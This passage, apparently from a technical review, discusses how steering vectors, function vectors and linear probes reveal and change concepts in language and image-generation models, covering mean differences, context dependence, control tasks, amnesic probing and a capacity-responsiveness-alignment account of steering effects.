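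The model passed this test. In two versions of the task, its next state followed from the edited bit 80 and 91 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent after random edits to the same number of dimensions. When the researchers swapped the next move, the predicted state changed to match. Their edit was the difference between the mean activations for the two states, restricted to 16 directions. The results show that a mean difference can change a value that a model uses. However, the researchers had fine-tuned this model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write out every state, which made it unusually clear where to intervene.

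They then examined function vectors, which drive a model's performance on a task, in two more familiar settings. A Qwen model changed verbs from present to past tense, and a Llama model translated English into Spanish. Each prompt gives ten examples of the task and then a new word. A shuffled prompt pairs the example words with the wrong answers, so "dog" might go with "gato". The function vector is an average of attention outputs on correct prompts, and adding it when the model runs on a shuffled prompt makes the right answer more probable.

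If the vector works by recreating the model's natural state, copying the activation from the matching correct prompt should work too. The vector should also work when its length equals the size of the difference between the correct and shuffled activations. The table shows how much each intervention at the last token favoured the right answer, relative to copying the correct activations at the chosen layer and every later one.

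| Intervention | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the function vector at natural length | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the function vector at full length | 54% | 82% |

At full length, the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so they were not reproducing the activation that the model normally has at that layer and position. In another test, Shih and colleagues changed which labels stood for the answers. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse with the labels and remained partly tied to the old ones.

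The study covers one task and one layer for each model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there. They edited only the last token, fairly early in the network. The model may collect information about the task from the ten examples over many later layers. No single early activation would then contain all of it, which could explain why copying one had so little effect. The model may still represent the task in a form that spans several layers or tokens, but the success of a function vector is not evidence that it does.

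### Do trained vectors exploit odd regions?

The main reply to Hewitt is that gradient descent searches thousands of dimensions for any push that produces the desired output, so it may find directions along which ordinary text never moves the activations. Even in the two-dimensional film-review example, it would choose a push along (1, 1), although sentiment changes only x. A mean difference is at least computed from activations the model had while reading text.

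Hewitt rejects the distinction, arguing that trained vectors steer better and damage the quality of the text less, and that a mean of high-dimensional activations is itself an odd object. Hewitt also asks anyone who thinks naturalness matters to define it and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. That request is fair, but the argument about performance is weak, because the vector with the largest effect on the output needn't be the one that describes how a concept in the text changes the activation.

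We could call a push natural if it resembles a contextual displacement in both direction and length. If Hewitt's vectors fail that test, the experiments show that later layers can respond nonlinearly to a direction, but not that they do so for the directions of ordinary concepts. Some evidence suggests that layers respond more predictably to those directions. When Scherbakov and colleagues increased the strength of their mean differences fivefold, the answers expressed the intended concepts more clearly but became less fluent. Beaglehole and colleagues combined two concepts by adding their vectors. Neither group was looking for the abrupt changes of task that Hewitt produced, so a direct test would repeat both of Hewitt's experiments using mean differences from matched pairs, over a wide range of strengths.

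The reply also applies, at least in part, to the random directions of Hsu and colleagues, because gradient descent chose the directions' strength in every context. It does not apply to the results of Braun or of Yuan and Vlachos, whose mean-difference vectors failed for more ordinary reasons, such as disagreement between examples or a confounded label.

The function vectors are harder to classify because they average activity on ordinary prompts, but the method partly optimises for the output by selecting the attention heads that most improve the answer. Shih and colleagues therefore tested the plain mean difference between correct and shuffled prompts, scaled to the same length as the function vector. In Llama, it achieved at most 9 per cent of the reference effect. In Qwen, it achieved between 61 and 67 per cent, but so did a function vector for a different task. A natural direction can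 therefore have a weak effect, or one that is not specific to the task.

Length is a problem for every method that adds a vector. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) describe the criticism that addition can make activations much longer than usual, taking them outside the range the model normally encounters and degrading its output. For example, adding a vector at right angles to an activation of the same length makes the result 41 per cent longer than the original activation. Even a mean difference from perfectly matched reviews can therefore produce an unnatural activation if the researcher multiplies it by a large enough number. Aparin and Gaintseva propose specifying the angle and the length separately instead of using a single strength.

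### What successful steering establishes

Suppose a researcher adds a vector at strength 2 to a model's activations for 100 review prompts, and the model writes 90 positive reviews instead of 50. With suitable controls for chance, this shows that the vector caused the change at that strength and in those contexts. That may be enough for someone who only needs more positive reviews from similar prompts.

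The result leaves open whether strength 4 would make the reviews more positive still, whether the vector would work on news articles, and whether the model would write positive reviews of films that the prompt describes as terrible. If it did, that would suggest the vector makes certain words more likely rather than changing the model's assessment of the film. The researcher can test all three directly. To claim that the vector is the model's representation of positive sentiment, they would also need to show that positive text moves the activations along it and that later layers use that movement.

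## Does a concept have the same effect in every context?

A contextual concept vector is an average, and an average can misdescribe every case that went into it. In the film reviews, positive sentiment moved the activation by (3, 1) in "The acting, on the whole, was …" and by (1, −1) in "My sister found the ending …". The average of these two displacements is (2, 0), but their cosine is only

(3 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / (√10 × √2) = 2 / 4.47 ≈ 0.45

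Both displacements raise the first number, and so does their average. The second number rises in one context and falls in the other, which the average doesn't show. If those changes are random, averaging removes noise. But if sentiment reliably raises the second number in remarks about acting and lowers it in remarks about endings, averaging removes a real effect of context, and two vectors would describe the model better than one.

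Collecting more text doesn't settle which of these is true. Scherbakov and colleagues found that their story vectors barely changed from one large sample of stories to another, so they measured the averages precisely, but the displacements behind an average could still point in very different directions. Similarly, we can know a country's average height to the millimetre even though individual heights vary widely.

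### What to report besides the average

The first thing to add is the spread. The two displacements differ from their average by (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each of these deviations has a squared length of 2. For any set of displacements,

average squared length = squared length of the average + average squared deviation

Here that is 6 = 4 + 2, so the average displacement accounts for two thirds of the total. With only a few contexts, this is weak evidence of a common effect, because even unrelated displacements rarely cancel out completely. If n unrelated displacements have equal length, their average would account for about 1/n of the total, which is half when n is 2 and 1 per cent when n is 100. A share of two thirds across 100 contexts would therefore be strong evidence of a common effect.

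It also helps to report the cosine between each displacement and the average. The cosines given earlier, 0.95 and 0.71, are also somewhat inflated, because each displacement was included in the average. Comparing each displacement with the average of the others avoids this. The lowest cosines are as important as the typical one, since they identify the contexts where the vector fits badly. If the displacements differ only in length, a single direction is enough, but its strength has to vary with the context.

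The most demanding check is to predict the displacement in a context that played no part in building the vector. With the three film reviews, we can leave out one at a time and use the average of the other two as the prediction:

| Displacement left out | Prediction | Squared error | Squared error of predicting no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 4 |
| (3, 1) | (1.5, −0.5) | 4.5 | 10 |
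| (1, −1) | (2.5, 0.5) | 4.5 | 2 |

The average cuts the overall squared error from 16 to 9. But the overall figure doesn't show that, in the last row, the average does worse than assuming that sentiment has no effect.

### How context moves a thousand words

Hu, Niu and Varma, in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, keep the concept fixed and change the context. They put about 1,000 English words, one at a time, into a neutral sentence containing only an instruction to think of the concept. They also put each word into five other sentences, which direct the model's attention to the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. For each word, they subtract the activation in the neutral sentence from the activation in each of the other five.

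They also call this difference a contextual displacement, although it is the effect of the context on a word rather than the effect of a concept in a context. The two effects are closely linked. Switching from the sentence about the ending to the sentence about the acting moves the positive film review by (6, 3) − (0, −2) = (6, 5), and the negative one by (3, 2) − (−1, −1) = (4, 3). These movements differ by (2, 2). The sentiment displacements, (3, 1) for the acting and (1, −1) for the ending, also differ by (2, 2). The two differences are always equal because both calculations add and subtract the same four activations. So if a change of context moved every text by the same vector, sentiment would have the same effect in both contexts.

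Hu, Niu and Varma found that context moves different words by different vectors. They measured these displacements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, at three depths in each. The first principal component explained only 7 to 15 per cent of the variance, and they conclude that no single direction dominates.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculation first subtracts the average displacement, which removes what the words' displacements have in common. The researchers' other measure, the angle between each displacement and the central direction of all the displacements, is more informative. The mean squared angle was 0.43 to 0.75 squared radians, which corresponds to a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees, compared with close to 90 for random directions. A shared direction accounts for very roughly half of a typical displacement's squared length. Some of that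 half probably reflects the wording of the sentences, which is the same for every word.

The other half is partly predictable. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less (correlations between −0.22 and −0.32), and concrete words tended to stay closer to the central direction than abstract ones (−0.21 to −0.41). These relationships were consistent across the four models but modest, and even the strongest explains only about 17 per cent of the variation in the words' rankings.

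Hu, Niu and Varma also tested whether the pattern carries over from one model to another. To predict the displacement of "grief" in Llama-3.1-8B, their method averages Llama's own displacements for all the words in a training set, weighting each word by its similarity to "grief" in Qwen2.5-7B. If "grief" moves much like "sorrow" and "regret" in Qwen, those two words get large weights. The two models' coordinates don't have to match, because only the weights come from Qwen.

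The researchers tried this on held-out words in three target models. They subtracted the average displacement before scoring the predictions, so the shared direction could not raise the scores. The predictions still pointed towards the true displacements more than expected by chance, while predictions with shuffled weights had cosines near zero, so the word-specific part of the displacements is not just noise. Across a larger set of models, those with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also tended to resemble Qwen2.5-32B more (correlation 0.78). The cause is unclear, since better models may also have better training data.

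This suggests that a single concept vector captures a substantial effect shared across contexts but misses a part that varies systematically with context. These experiments used single words in a handful of artificial English sentences, so they don't measure how large that part is for sentiment or truthfulness.

### The same task in different question formats

Contexts can also differ in form. Opiełka and colleagues studied seven relations between words, such as antonyms, synonyms and the past tense. Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation and then a new word. They wrote 50 prompts for each relation in each of three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They used two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

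They built two vectors for each relation from the outputs of attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer. A large model has thousands of heads, so how they are selected matters.

For function vectors, researchers selected attention heads by their causal effect on the answer. They tested each head separately on a prompt whose examples no longer illustrated the relation, such as "house → cold". They replaced the head's output with its average output on correct prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

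Concept vectors use heads selected for how consistently they represent a relation. The selection method, representational similarity analysis, compares a head's outputs on every pair of prompts and gives the head a high score if prompts about the same relation produce similar outputs even when their formats differ. It does not use the model's answers.

Function vectors and concept vectors were both computed by summing the outputs of the highest-scoring heads, but the two methods selected different heads. In all four models, the two sets of top five heads did not overlap. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for different relations had an average cosine of 0.90 when the prompts had the same type of format. The average for concept vectors was 0.55, so they also retained some information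 about format.

Antonym vectors from different formats can be nearly orthogonal even if the model represents the relation the same way in each format. These vectors are sums of outputs with no baseline subtracted, so a large format component can hide a shared relation component. For example, suppose the first two numbers in (10, 0, 1) and (0, 10, 1) represent the format and the third represents the relation. The relation is identical in both vectors, but their cosine is only 0.01. Subtracting each format's average over all the relations would help to show whether the model represents antonyms differently in each format or the format component is hiding a shared representation.

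The steering tests are more informative. Opiełka and colleagues gave the model a prompt with three examples of antonyms, then two of English-to-French translation, and then a new word. Without steering, models tend to continue with translation, and the steering was meant to make them give the antonym. For the word "salty" in Llama 3.1 70B, the table shows the token whose probability rose most, and by how many percentage points.

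| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions, French | "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector works slightly better when the formats match. A function vector from French prompts promotes fragments of French words, probably including the start of "sucré", and one from multiple-choice prompts promotes the bracket that begins an answer such as "(b)". The concept vector promotes "sweet" in every case. This is a favourable example, because the researchers had used antonym prompts to choose the steering strength and the number of heads. But across the models, concept vectors from different formats also changed the predictions more consistently than function vectors did, although their effects were smaller when the formats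 matched.

Adding a concept vector had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, which is a serious limitation. Concept vectors seem to strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests and let the prompt determine the form of the answer. In a Spanish version of the test, for example, concept vectors from English prompts made the model more likely to give Spanish antonyms. Function vectors are better for getting a model to start a task.

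Testing heads only within a single format might have caused the researchers to miss the concept-vector heads. To check, they transferred head outputs between formats, for example from multiple-choice prompts to open questions. This again identified some of the function-vector heads and none of the concept-vector heads. A representation can therefore be stable across contexts without being the main cause of the answer.

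### Building a vector from one context

Some researchers avoid the problem of averaging over contexts by using only one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether Anthropic's Claude models can report a concept that a researcher has added to their activations. Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "bread", and recorded the activation just before the answer. The vector for bread is this activation minus the average activation for 100 other words in the same prompt.

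This method needs no matched pairs and works the same way for any word. Lindsey explains that more natural examples are hard to compare because different models may represent a concept at different points in the same prompt. The subtraction can't remove what is specific to asking about bread rather than mentioning it in a story. At the position Lindsey chose, the model is about to write an explanation, so the vector may partly represent a plan to talk about bread. Lindsey acknowledges that the vectors may carry unintended meanings.

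We can test such a vector by using it in other contexts. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added one of 50 concept vectors and asked the model whether it detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey also asked the model to write an unrelated sentence while thinking about a given word, such as "aquariums". The activations on that sentence aligned more with the word's vector than with vectors for control words. The vectors therefore keep at least some of their meaning outside the prompts that produced them. The low success rate on the first test has many possible causes besides the vectors.

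The 500 vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which are made the same way, have an average length of 4,664, with a standard deviation of 982. The main experiments multiply them all by the same strength, so some concepts get a considerably larger push than others. A concept may have a weak effect simply because its vector is short.

### Building a vector from many stories

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied emotions across a much broader set of contexts. For each of 171 emotions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics in which a character experiences that emotion, for a total of 205,200 stories. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token on, then over all the stories for an emotion. From this they subtracted the average over all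 emotions, which cancels most of what the shared topics contribute.

To remove some remaining confounds, the researchers then found the main directions that together account for half the variance in activations on emotionally neutral text, and subtracted each emotion vector's components along them. This made the readings less noisy from token to token but did not change the main findings.

The vectors worked well outside the stories. The researchers wrote messages that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one from a parent whose daughter has just taken her first steps. The activations before the model's reply generally aligned most with the vectors for the expected emotions. The researchers also added vectors to the descriptions of activities. The model chose an activity more often when they added the vector for "blissful" and less often when they added the one for "hostile".

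However, the study also found that an emotion's direction changes almost completely depending on whether the emotion belongs to the current speaker or the other person. The researchers generated conversations between a human and an AI assistant, assigned each speaker a random emotion, and computed separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other person's. For the same emotion, the two vectors were nearly orthogonal. The results were similar whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and when the two were replaced with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

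Suppose the vectors for "the speaker is sad" and "the other person is sad" were orthogonal and equal in length. Their average would have a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would look like a reasonable vector for sadness even though it mixed the two. Whether this is one concept with two effects or two concepts is partly a matter of definition. A more narrowly defined concept is likely to have a more uniform effect, but its vector covers fewer contexts.

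The relations between emotions were much the same in both sets of vectors. If two emotions had similar vectors when they belonged to the speaker, they usually had similar vectors when they belonged to the other person. Hu, Niu and Varma observed something comparable across models, where words keep their relations to each other although their coordinates differ.

Sofroniew and colleagues also show why the choice of held-out contexts matters. They wanted a probe that would detect a character's underlying emotion at every token, even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. They trained a classifier on five kinds of generated conversation and tested it on a held-out tenth of them. Its accuracy in choosing among 15 emotions ranged from 39 to 83 per cent, depending on the kind of conversation, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. But when they ran it on a large collection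 of ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned peculiarities of the generated conversations. The held-out conversations would have shared those peculiarities, so testing on them would not have revealed the problem.

The stories cover far more contexts than Lindsey's single request, but they are all short pieces of fiction by one model. Both collections include a vector for sadness, but the vectors come from different models, so we cannot compare them directly. A request about a word works well for comparing hundreds of concepts under identical conditions with little compute. A researcher needs varied contexts, preferably from several genres, to support a claim about a concept's effect across ordinary text.

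### Concept vectors in image generators

In a diffusion model, the denoising step is also part of the context, and a vector from one step may not suit another. Researchers therefore computed a separate vector for each layer at each of 20 steps in PixArt-α, an image generator built from transformer layers. They wrote 35 pairs of prompts for each concept, such as "A happy person in a park" and "A sad person in a park". For each prompt, they recorded the output of the cross-attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from the prompt, and averaged it over all the image patches. Each vector was the mean difference between these averages over the pairs.

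They then divided all the vectors for a step by the same number, so a single setting controls the strength at every layer, and layers where the concept makes a larger difference still receive a larger push.

To check whether 35 pairs were enough, the researchers added the pairs one at a time and measured the cosine similarity between the running average and the final one. This is a weak test, because the final average contains the same pairs and the similarity must reach 1 at the end. Even with 35 unrelated displacements, it would be about √(30/35) = 0.93 after 30 pairs. Comparing vectors from separate sets of pairs, as Scherbakov and colleagues did with stories, would be more convincing.

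Steering worked well for emotions and artistic styles, and stronger steering generally made the concept more visible. A surprise vector derived only from prompts about people also made a cat look surprised. Local details were harder to control, as expected from a method that adds the same vector to every part of the image.

Some concepts also seem to need more than one direction. Steering with the first two principal components together gave better-looking results than steering with the first alone.

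Adding a concept worked more reliably than subtracting one, probably because of the prompt. If the prompt asks for a watercolour, cross-attention brings that information in again at every layer and every step, which counteracts subtracting the watercolour vector. If the prompt doesn't mention a style, it doesn't counteract adding the vector. Similarly, adding two concept vectors usually gave a coherent image, but adding one and subtracting the other was much less stable.

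The choice of baseline may also matter. Subtracting a happy-minus-sad vector moves the activation towards sadness, which the model encounters in training. If a vector instead compares a concept with its absence, subtracting it from an image without the concept pushes the activation beyond absence, to a point that may not correspond to anything. Lindsey saw a similar problem in language models. Subtracting a concept vector made Claude report an injected thought about as often as adding one did, but the words Claude named after subtraction followed no clear pattern.

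*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) divides the denoising steps into a few groups and uses one set of vectors for each group, instead of computing a new vector for every step. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and these also get separate vectors. Each vector is otherwise the same for every prompt, starting noise pattern and part of the image, so vectors fitted at one image resolution also work at another.

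### When a concept takes hold

A vector can describe a step accurately and still have little influence on the picture if earlier steps have already determined whether the concept appears. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Görgün, Sammani and colleagues test when this happens by changing the prompt partway through generation. For example, they start with "a realistic photo of a person", switch to a prompt for an old person at a chosen step, and let the model finish. They then use another AI model to check whether the person in the picture is old.

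The study repeats this with different starting noise and at different steps, which gives a success rate for each step. It excludes starting noise that would have produced an old person anyway. It covers five image generators and about 800 combinations of concepts and scenes.

Style, colour, weather, season and time of day settled early in generation, so changing the prompt later had little effect. Age and gender usually settled around the middle, and accessories later still. On a time scale from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture), introducing an accessory still succeeded half the time at 0.41 in Stable Diffusion XL. In the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, the success rate fell to half earlier, at 0.53 for accessories and 0.69 for physical traits.

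Earlier changes succeed more often but alter more of the original picture. Görgün and colleagues found the best compromise at steps where the success rate was between 50 and 70 per cent. They also tried the reverse, removing a concept from the prompt partway through, but the results were less stable and harder to interpret.

These experiments change the prompt, not the activations, so they don't show directly when a steering vector will work. A strong steering vector might still change a picture after a new prompt no longer can. But the experiments suggest that steering should include the early steps to change the season, and can start later to add glasses, which preserves more of the picture.

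The latest step at which a model can add a concept also depends on the context. In general, Stable Diffusion XL had to add a concept earlier when it was unusual for the scene. It could add a baby to a playground later than to a bus stop, and a cat to a living room later than it could add a horse. It could add medical scrubs later to a person in a hospital than to a person in the street, but a suit later to the person in the street. If a researcher finds the best step for "baby" using only playgrounds, steering at that step may be too late in other scenes and fail even if the vector's direction is right.

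## Does information a probe can read get used by the model?

Suppose a linear probe at layer 10 of a language model separates positive film reviews from negative ones almost perfectly. Later layers may use the sentiment information to change which words the model is likely to produce. The information may also be present but unused. For example, if the prompt asks how many commas a review contains, the activations can still reveal the review's sentiment, although the answer doesn't depend on it. Or the probe may be accurate because it memorised which words go with which label, or because it learned a cue, such as length, that correlates with sentiment in the data.

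*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes between information that an observer could decode from a system's internal state and information that later stages use. Neuroscientists also draw this distinction for the brain. The paper recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether the later stages respond as expected. This test is worth running only if the probe has already found something in the activations.

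### Control tasks and simple baselines

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to recognise 45 parts of speech. They also created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, used wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't represent tags invented after its training, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

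| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was 0.1 points better than the linear one at predicting parts of speech and more than 20 points better at memorising random tags. Its high part-of-speech accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. But the linear probe also got 71 per cent of the random tags right, so restricting a probe to linear functions doesn't rule out memorisation.

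Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to the random-tag control. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas in the control task it always has the same tag. Unlike in the real task, the best strategy there is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for new words. A low score on random tags shows that a probe is bad at memorising words, but the probe may still use other shortcuts.

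Researchers can design a control around the shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat it by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

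A probe may rely on a cue that accompanies the concept, which random labels don't reveal. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) mentions earlier work in which highly accurate probes had learned the format of the task. Training a classifier on the text alone is a useful check. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) used 1,128 educational questions at six levels of cognitive complexity, from remembering a fact to creating something new. Probes identified the level about 90 per cent of the time. A classifier given only word frequencies was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. Much of the probes' success could therefore come from words such as "define" and "design", although word frequencies don't account for all of it.

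Gangloff found that mean differences for 201 mathematical concepts separated texts about a concept from other texts with an average AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79, while word statistics alone reached 0.98. Comparison with a text-only baseline can also support a probe. Another of Gangloff's probes classified statements such as "S₃ is an abelian group" as true or false, for mathematical structures missing from its training data. Its AUROC on the hardest comparisons was about 0.85 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion one, while a probe on word counts scored 0.20. The two models evidently represent more than the vocabulary of the statements, but these scores don't show whether they use that information.

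### Removing the information

If a model uses a piece of information, deleting it should change the model's behaviour. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied this idea to BERT, a language model that predicts individual words in a sentence. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the probe's directions from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the reduced activations.

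Deleting any large part of an activation harms performance, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 per cent of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
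| Part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Removing part-of-speech information hurt it far more than removing random directions did. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not at the end, where they removed the information. Across six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much removal hurt performance. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that high probe accuracy doesn't mean the model uses the information.

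In this version of the test, BERT could see the word it had to predict. With the word hidden, accuracy was 58 per cent before anything was removed, and removing information about phrase boundaries lowered it by about one point. The test also could no longer show whether BERT used grammatical relations, because removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy just as much.

The film review example shows why the method removes so much. The best probe in that example is (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves the component along (1, 1), which still detects sentiment with an AUROC of 0.67. The method therefore has to remove (1, 1) as well, which leaves nothing of the activation. Removing the direction of the mean difference, (2, 0), instead deletes only x, and the remaining y contains no information about sentiment.

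*LEACE* (2023) makes the same criticism of the original method. In its tests, that method removed hundreds of dimensions and still left some part-of-speech information after 20 rounds. LEACE instead calculates directly how to change the activations so that no linear classifier can recover the concept. With this more precise removal, the effect of part of speech on BERT was concentrated in layer 11, although linear probes read part of speech best from earlier layers. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original method with LEACE and with mean projection, which removes the differences between class means. In two of three cases, random removal did more damage than the original method, so those results are no evidence that the model used the property. Random removal never did more damage than either of the newer methods.

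All these methods remove only what a linear probe can read. A model could still use a nonlinear version of the information, or a copy at another token, so unchanged behaviour after removal is weaker evidence about whether the model uses the information than changed behaviour is.

An activation can also affect the answer when a probe reads little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the activation that correspond to the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but replacing them had no effect on the answer. The effect of readable information also differs between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between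 a category and its parent were linearly readable in four models, but that the directions for them often had only weak control over the predictions of Qwen3 14B.

### Three factors behind a direction's effect

Removing information about a property shows whether a model uses it overall. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) explains why pushing along a direction may have little effect, and why the effect varies with context.

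They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by P, the total probability of the next tokens that express it. Let p be the probability of each token, and let r be 1 for a token that expresses the concept and 0 for any other, so that P = Σ r × p. Adding a small vector v to an activation changes the score z of every token. To first order,

Δz = J × v

where J, the Jacobian, lists how fast each token's score changes with each number in the activation. The model then converts scores into probabilities. If every score rises by the same amount, no probability changes, so a token gains only if its score rises by more than the average:

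Δp = p × (Δz − average Δz)

The average here gives each token a weight equal to its probability. Adding up the changes for the tokens that express the concept gives

ΔP = Σ r × p × (Δz − average Δz)

This sum is the covariance of r and Δz, with the same weights. Since a covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation,

ΔP = σ(Δz) × σ(r) × correlation(r, Δz)

**Capacity**, σ(Δz), measures how much the push changes the output. It is zero if later layers don't use the direction or if the push raises every score by the same amount.

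**Responsiveness**, σ(r), depends only on the context and equals √(P × (1 − P)). It is largest when P is 0.5. If the concept's tokens are almost impossible or almost certain, a small push can't change their probability much.

**Alignment**, the correlation, measures whether the push favours the concept's tokens in particular. It is negative if the push favours other tokens instead.

For example, suppose the next word of a review is "great" with probability 0.2, "dull" with 0.3 and "long" with 0.5, and only "great" expresses positive sentiment. A push raises the score of "great" by 0.1, lowers that of "dull" by 0.1 and leaves "long" unchanged. The average change is 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01, so the probability of "great" rises by about 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.01) = 0.022. Multiplying the capacity (0.07), responsiveness (0.4) and alignment (0.79) also gives 0.022. The exact rise is 0.023.

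Capacity is closely related to side effects because a direction with high capacity changes the output more, whether or not the change is intended. When steering is weak, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without steering is about half the square of σ(Δz), which is why the side effect Sadeghi and Becker measured grew with the square of the steering strength.

### What the factors look like in real models

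Shafran and Geva tested the formula on 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Another language model completed 304 sentence openings with and without each concept. The researchers counted a token as expressing the concept if it appeared in the training completions with the concept and never in those without it. With only a few hundred completions, the resulting list of tokens will also contain incidental words.

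In a given context, the output was sensitive to an effective number of only 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1 per cent of the dimensions in the residual stream. Mean differences had a median capacity 26 per cent higher than ordinary linear probes and 90 per cent higher than random directions. Probes therefore often rely on directions that have little effect on later layers.

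Even under strong pushes, tokens that were already among the most probable 2.5 per cent received about 94.5 per cent of all gains in probability, as long as the text stayed reasonably fluent. Pushes in random directions produced the same pattern, so the context, not the choice of vector, limits the effect of a push.

Alignment varied most. The researchers calculated the best direction for promoting a concept separately in each context. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept were almost perpendicular, and a direction taken from another context had less than a tenth of the alignment of the context's own direction. In later layers, it had at most 40 per cent of that alignment. The researchers fitted each direction to a single context, so these results don't rule out a shared direction that works moderately well in all of them.

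The effect of adding a vector also depends on the token where it is added. In one experiment, a vector for green was added at different tokens in "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The last token had over three times the capacity of earlier ones, but the alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Adding the vector at "green" therefore raised the probability of answering "green" 3.2 times as much as adding it at the last token.

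On ordinary web text, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84 per cent and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 per cent, while low alignment could make the vector suppress its own concept. For tiny pushes, these results follow from the formula. In the experiment, the formula also described the effects of the larger pushes researchers actually use. When the researchers steered only a quarter of the tokens, choosing those with the largest predicted effect beat a random choice in 19 of 20 settings, by 44 per cent on average.

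### Causal probes

If ordinary probes rely on directions that later layers don't use, a researcher can exclude those directions during training. Shafran and Geva averaged the model's sensitivity over many contexts and kept the 128 directions with the highest capacity. They then trained a linear probe, projecting its weights onto the span of these directions after every step. They call the result a causal probe.

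Causal probes scored better than ordinary probes as steering vectors in all four models. The median improvement was 118 per cent in Gemma-2-9B, 57 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B, 23 per cent in Mistral-7B and 17 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. A language model rated the steered text on how well it expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The researchers chose the best strength for each vector separately, so the ordinary probes didn't score lower merely because the steering was too weak.

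Detection accuracy fell from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, which means errors rose by about 55 per cent, from 6.2 to 9.6 per hundred texts. The causal probes also often steered no better than the mean difference, which requires no Jacobians and no training. They are most useful when a single vector is needed for both detection and steering. They also show that much of a probe's failure at steering comes from directions that add little to its detection accuracy.

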